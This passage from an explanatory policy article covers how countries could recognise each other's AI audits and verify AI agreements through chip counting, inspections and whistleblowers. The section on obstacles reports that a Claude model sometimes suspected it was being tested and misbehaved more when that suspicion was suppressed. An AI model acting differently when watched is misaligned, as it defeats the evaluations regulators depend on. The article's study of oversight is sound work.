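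The promise is only that developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it need not change anything. Stanciuc also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Dutch list. Governments can still test these companies' released models and put the results in the repository, but they would have much more trouble learning about unreleased ones.

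### One model in two countries

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. For example, a company in country A that wanted to sell its AI model in country B would not need to have it tested or approved again there.

Suppose a laboratory in Country A gives an AI model called Heron 100 hacking tasks, and Heron completes 14. Before Country B relies on that score, it needs some assurance that the laboratory is competent. Country B can't inspect every foreign laboratory, so each country would have a national body that accredits its own laboratories, and the two bodies would check each other's work. The test certificate should also state how much access the laboratory had, because a year inside the company justifies more confidence than a three-week test.

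Suppose A allows models that complete up to 20% of the tasks, while B's limit is 10%. B can accept the score as accurate and still refuse to let the company sell Heron. Recognising A's result is therefore much easier for B than recognising A's decision, because B can still choose how much risk to take. The score is also uncertain. With 100 tasks, Heron's true success rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%, a range that includes both limits. If Heron completed 140 of 1,000 tasks, the range would shrink to roughly 12–16%, and Heron would fairly clearly meet A's limit but not B's.

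Next, country B has to confirm that the Heron model on sale is the one country A tested. The company could change a filter or give the model new tools without altering the model itself. The two countries would have to agree which changes cancel the certificate, and A would have to tell B about them. B would probably still test a few things for itself, such as whether the safeguards work in its own language.

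Six months later, somebody in B gets Heron to write a working computer virus. B needs the right to suspend sales immediately, and A must be required to reopen its assessment, because otherwise B would suffer the harm from A's mistakes.

Illinois law includes a simple form of recognition, but only for federal rules. A developer can comply with the Illinois rules by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that rule requires independent audits. If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it also violates Illinois law. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would accept a foreign standard. It would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.

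### What gets in the way

The Network's pilot showed that even friendly institutes can get different scores from the same model. A standard can specify the test settings, but developers may then train their models to do well on that test. Countries would therefore have to share the method while keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly.

Models that recognise a test are a more serious problem. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected a laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model can behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat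 more often in some of the tests. An auditor with only customer access could not have run that experiment. If country A's laboratory had no deeper access, country B should be wary of a good result.

Giving auditors deeper access to AI models puts trade secrets at risk. Companies already let outsiders study sensitive records before a merger, using small teams that stay out of business decisions. Anthropic and the British institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator run tests while each side keeps its own material private, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Legal barriers may be harder to overcome than technical ones. Export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical information, so one country's experts might be unable to check another country's models even if the company were willing.

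Some findings, such as a way for Heron to break into banks, are too dangerous to publish. The Paris repository will leave them out because it covers only non-sensitive findings. Regulators could exchange the full reports in confidence, but few governments trust each other enough to do so.

Illinois forbids a company to link an auditor's fee to the result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in 2000 from Enron, an energy company it audited, which collapsed the next year. For audits at the third level, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay. Illinois already allows a state agency to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. A similar charge could fund auditors chosen by the state, which seems better than letting companies pick their own.

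### What aviation suggests

When an aircraft maker's national regulator certifies a new design, other countries often accept much of that work under bilateral agreements. AI has no equivalent arrangement. Such agreements are easier to reach for aircraft because regulators have developed detailed common rules over decades, and a certified aircraft doesn't change every few weeks, as an AI model can.

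The system still depends on trust, which a single failure can damage. American regulators had let Boeing do much of the certification work on its 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement would also need to let countries block a model or review it themselves, and countries would be wise not to accept a certificate that rests mainly on the developer's own statements.

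### Could China join?

China could fairly easily join the less sensitive parts of a shared auditing standard. It already belongs to the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, and it could agree on definitions and test methods without showing anyone its models. China and the United States are much less likely to accept each other's auditors.

Financial auditing offers some hope, because China can evidently accept foreign scrutiny of sensitive records when access to a market is valuable enough. For more than a decade it refused to let American inspectors check the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 the US Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China gave way. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong and found serious faults in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed.

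AI developers have less to gain from such a deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their leading models in mainland China, so a Chinese certificate would be of little use to them now. Chinese developers reach many foreign users by publishing their models' weights, which people can download without waiting for an auditor. Outsiders can study these models more closely than most American ones, but they learn little about how the developers trained them or what the developers have withheld.

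Brundage and colleagues think that checking a safety agreement between the United States and China may require the fourth level of audit, which is not yet feasible and comes close to one state inspecting another. For now, each country could have its own auditors test its companies' models using a shared public method. Neither country would have to trust the other's results, but each could run the same tests on any model its rival had released.

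## How could one country check that another keeps an AI agreement?

Governments can already find most of a rival's large data centres, but they have no reliable way to confirm what the chips inside computed. Building the tools to do that could take years. Inspectors could start counting chips much sooner if governments let them in.

An auditor usually works for a company that wants to pass the audit, but a government checking a rival has to assume that the rival government might help its companies cheat. A government will hold back its own developers only if it is fairly confident that its rival is doing the same.

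### Why count chips?

A frontier developer needs data, algorithms and compute. People can secretly copy data or algorithms onto a small drive, so a government can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

Few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

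A compute limit is a crude substitute for a limit on danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that proving a developer used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't prove that the model is safe. But governments could check such a limit without first agreeing on how to test the model.

### A large training run in numbers

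Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, the size at which the Illinois audit rule applies. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages at 40% of its top speed. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use.

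### Six ways to check

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and satellite images | Large data centres; sometimes secret plans | Small or disguised sites | Whatever spies can find | Yes |
| Chip registers | Who owns each chip and where it went | Smuggled chips; many older ones | Companies' customers and stocks | Partly |
| Location checks | Chips that have moved | Chips with faked signals | A chip's rough location | Not against a determined government |
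| Site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Undeclared sites; what the chips computed | A site's layout and security | Yes |
| Records of what chips computed | Banned training at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Models, code and data, unless well protected | No |
| Protected whistleblowers | Any cheating that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever staff reveal | Yes, if governments allow it |

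#### Intelligence and satellite images

Governments can use satellites to look for AI data centers without the other side's permission. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the cooling towers it needs look odd beside such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

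*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which software searched satellite images for known data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government can also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the number used for the run in the example.

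Electricity records help if the power company cooperates, though a steady 10-megawatt load might also be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

#### Chip registers

Under a chip register, manufacturers record every advanced chip they make, and owners report when they sell, move or destroy one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer a register to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

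A register works best for chips made after it starts. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Those million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example, although one owner is unlikely to have them all.

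Smuggling is the other weakness. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. A register that China had agreed to might miss fewer chips, because Chinese officials would have promised to help enforce it. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

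#### Location checks

A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. To fake the chip's location, someone could extract the secret key that identifies it and put the key in another device near the server.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips and is meant to stop smuggling. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do such checks.

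*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave location tracking built into chips its lowest rating for readiness. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nvidia, since tracking can catch a smuggler much more easily than a government that can take the chip apart in a laboratory. China would also be reluctant to trust a tracker that the United States designed to enforce its own export controls.

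#### Site inspection

Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to regular visits. The main practical problem is labour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspections take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

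The timing of audits also matters. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a cheat time to move chips elsewhere. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

Visitors may learn how a site is protected, and some sites are used for secret military work. The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment.

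An inspector can easily confirm that chips are switched off. If the chips are running, counting them doesn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model.

#### Records of what chips computed

To show what its chips did without giving away its models, a company could go through four steps:

1. The company declares each large job and produces a digital fingerprint of the model, code and data. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the files but would not match if the company swapped them later.
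2. Features in the chips, or separate devices attached to them, record evidence of what the chips did.
3. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work in a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and guard.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

If a company had faked 5% of the pieces, inspectors who reran 60 at random would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). This assumes that they can recognise a fake. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to forge results it never computed, and that tests for such forgeries need more research.

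Finding the banned run by adding up chip use gets harder as a country acquires more chips. A country with a million chips has 100 million chip-days available every 100 days, and the banned run needs only 2.9% of them. If inspectors estimated total chip use from power meters with a 5% error, they could miss the whole run.

Researchers disagree about where to put the recording equipment. Features inside the chip could give the most precise evidence, and some Nvidia chips already have a version of them. But Intel reported 55 flaws in such features in its own and AMD's products in 2024, and designers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, based on figures that Baker and colleagues cite. Harack and colleagues see no obvious solution to the problems of adding new features to chips. They favour separate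 devices, which they think engineers might build and install after as little as several months of focused work.

Checking that another country is keeping an AI agreement seems difficult. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. The research is also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but offers only a schematic design. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip to see whether it matched the declared work. A rival's data centre would have tens of thousands of chips, and its engineers would be trying to mislead the sensors.

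#### Protected whistleblowers

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 300 people knew about a banned training run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%.

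Governments could make insiders more likely to expose cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, so they can recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet them regularly in person and could offer rewards. But a government determined to cheat could staff a secret project with a few loyal people and watch them closely. Such a project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

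Harack and colleagues consider this method too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. But it would make other kinds of cheating riskier, because a government would need staff to tamper with sensors or falsify a register.

### Why a compute limit wears out

Each row below starts from the training run in the example and changes one thing.

| Change | Chips | Days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 100 | 40 MW |
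| The developer takes four times as long | 7,200 | 400 | 10 MW |
| Better algorithms cut the compute needed to an eighth | 3,600 | 100 | 5 MW |
| The developer spreads the run over 29 sites | 1,000 at each | 100 | 1.4 MW at each |

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit more lastingly than anything else. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match a model that first took 10^26 operations with only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. The agreement would allow that training run, and the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

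Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would start much lower, banning training above 10^24 operations and monitoring any above 10^22. A run at the upper limit needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, so the draft also requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, in a monitored site. Many universities and small companies would therefore come under inspection.

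MIRI's draft would also ban research into better algorithms. Such a ban is hard to verify because a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre. Baker and colleagues instead accept that no compute limit can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. This approach seems more realistic, but it offers less to anyone who thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

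Training an AI model across scattered sites was once too slow to be much of a threat, because chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will overcome this, so their scheme covers small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips instead. The 128 chips in a group could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still send text to customers, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

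Developers also use a lot of compute after the initial training. They might use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, then as many again to improve it by rewarding good answers. The total would be almost twice the limit, but they might claim to have obeyed it if the agreement covered only initial training. MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training. A finished model can also do better on hard problems if it has more time to work on them, and no training limit covers that.

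### How soon could it work?

| Study | What could work soon | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Inspections, if governments give access | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Inspections, tracking of chip shipments, espionage and whistleblowers | Controls built into chips, which lack working prototypes |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on data centres: a few years of serious effort |
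| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features and sensors that a government could not get round |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Control of known sites and new chips | Finding hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident than Baker and colleagues about controlling known sites, largely because they include shutting a site down as a last resort. A shutdown would stop a banned run, but it would also cut off any hospital or bank using the same chips.

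The studies agree that inspection could come first and that proving what chips computed is the hard part. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because they share some authors. Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and three MIRI papers. Most of these authors are also based in the West. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a recent exception, written by Chinese and Western researchers. It argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

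These timetables depend on money and political support. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of monitoring device, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work. Governments would have to spend far more to be ready within a few years.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for AI inspection. Its inspectors check that governments don't divert nuclear technology to military use (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). They compare a country's records with the material present, visit sites, install cameras and study satellite images. They also swab surfaces for tiny traces of uranium, which can reveal secret work long afterwards, but a chip keeps no such traces once someone has erased its memory.

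Baker and colleagues say that even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on American and Chinese spies, and smaller countries would have to decide whether to believe them.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable, because it depends on physics. The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. By contrast, the amount of compute an AI inspectorate would need to detect would keep shrinking.

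The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country can cheat on a treaty that has no inspections. A scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, exposed the scale of the secret Soviet weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Opponents of AI inspection could use both arguments.

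Biological weapons are hard to inspect because a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment. Frontier AI training currently looks more like uranium enrichment, since both need large specialised plants and rely on few suppliers. As the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls, AI will become more like biology and harder to inspect, so governments that want an inspection system have good reason to start soon.

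### Promises that need little checking

With an incident channel, like the one Stan (2026) describes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, each government can easily tell whether the other answers, but not whether it is reporting every incident. Agreements to pool money or chips for a shared project are fairly easy to verify, since the partners can see what the project does.

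If a country promised that its companies' public models would refuse to help make biological weapons, a rival could also check this, simply by asking the models for such help. The check would not cover unreleased models.

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is almost impossible to inspect, but breaking it would mainly endanger the country that broke it. Other military promises don't have that advantage. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes by itself, but that neither side has explained how this would work. Harack and colleagues think governments can verify rules on AI weapons only to a very limited extent today, and expect only modest improvement even after five years of serious effort.
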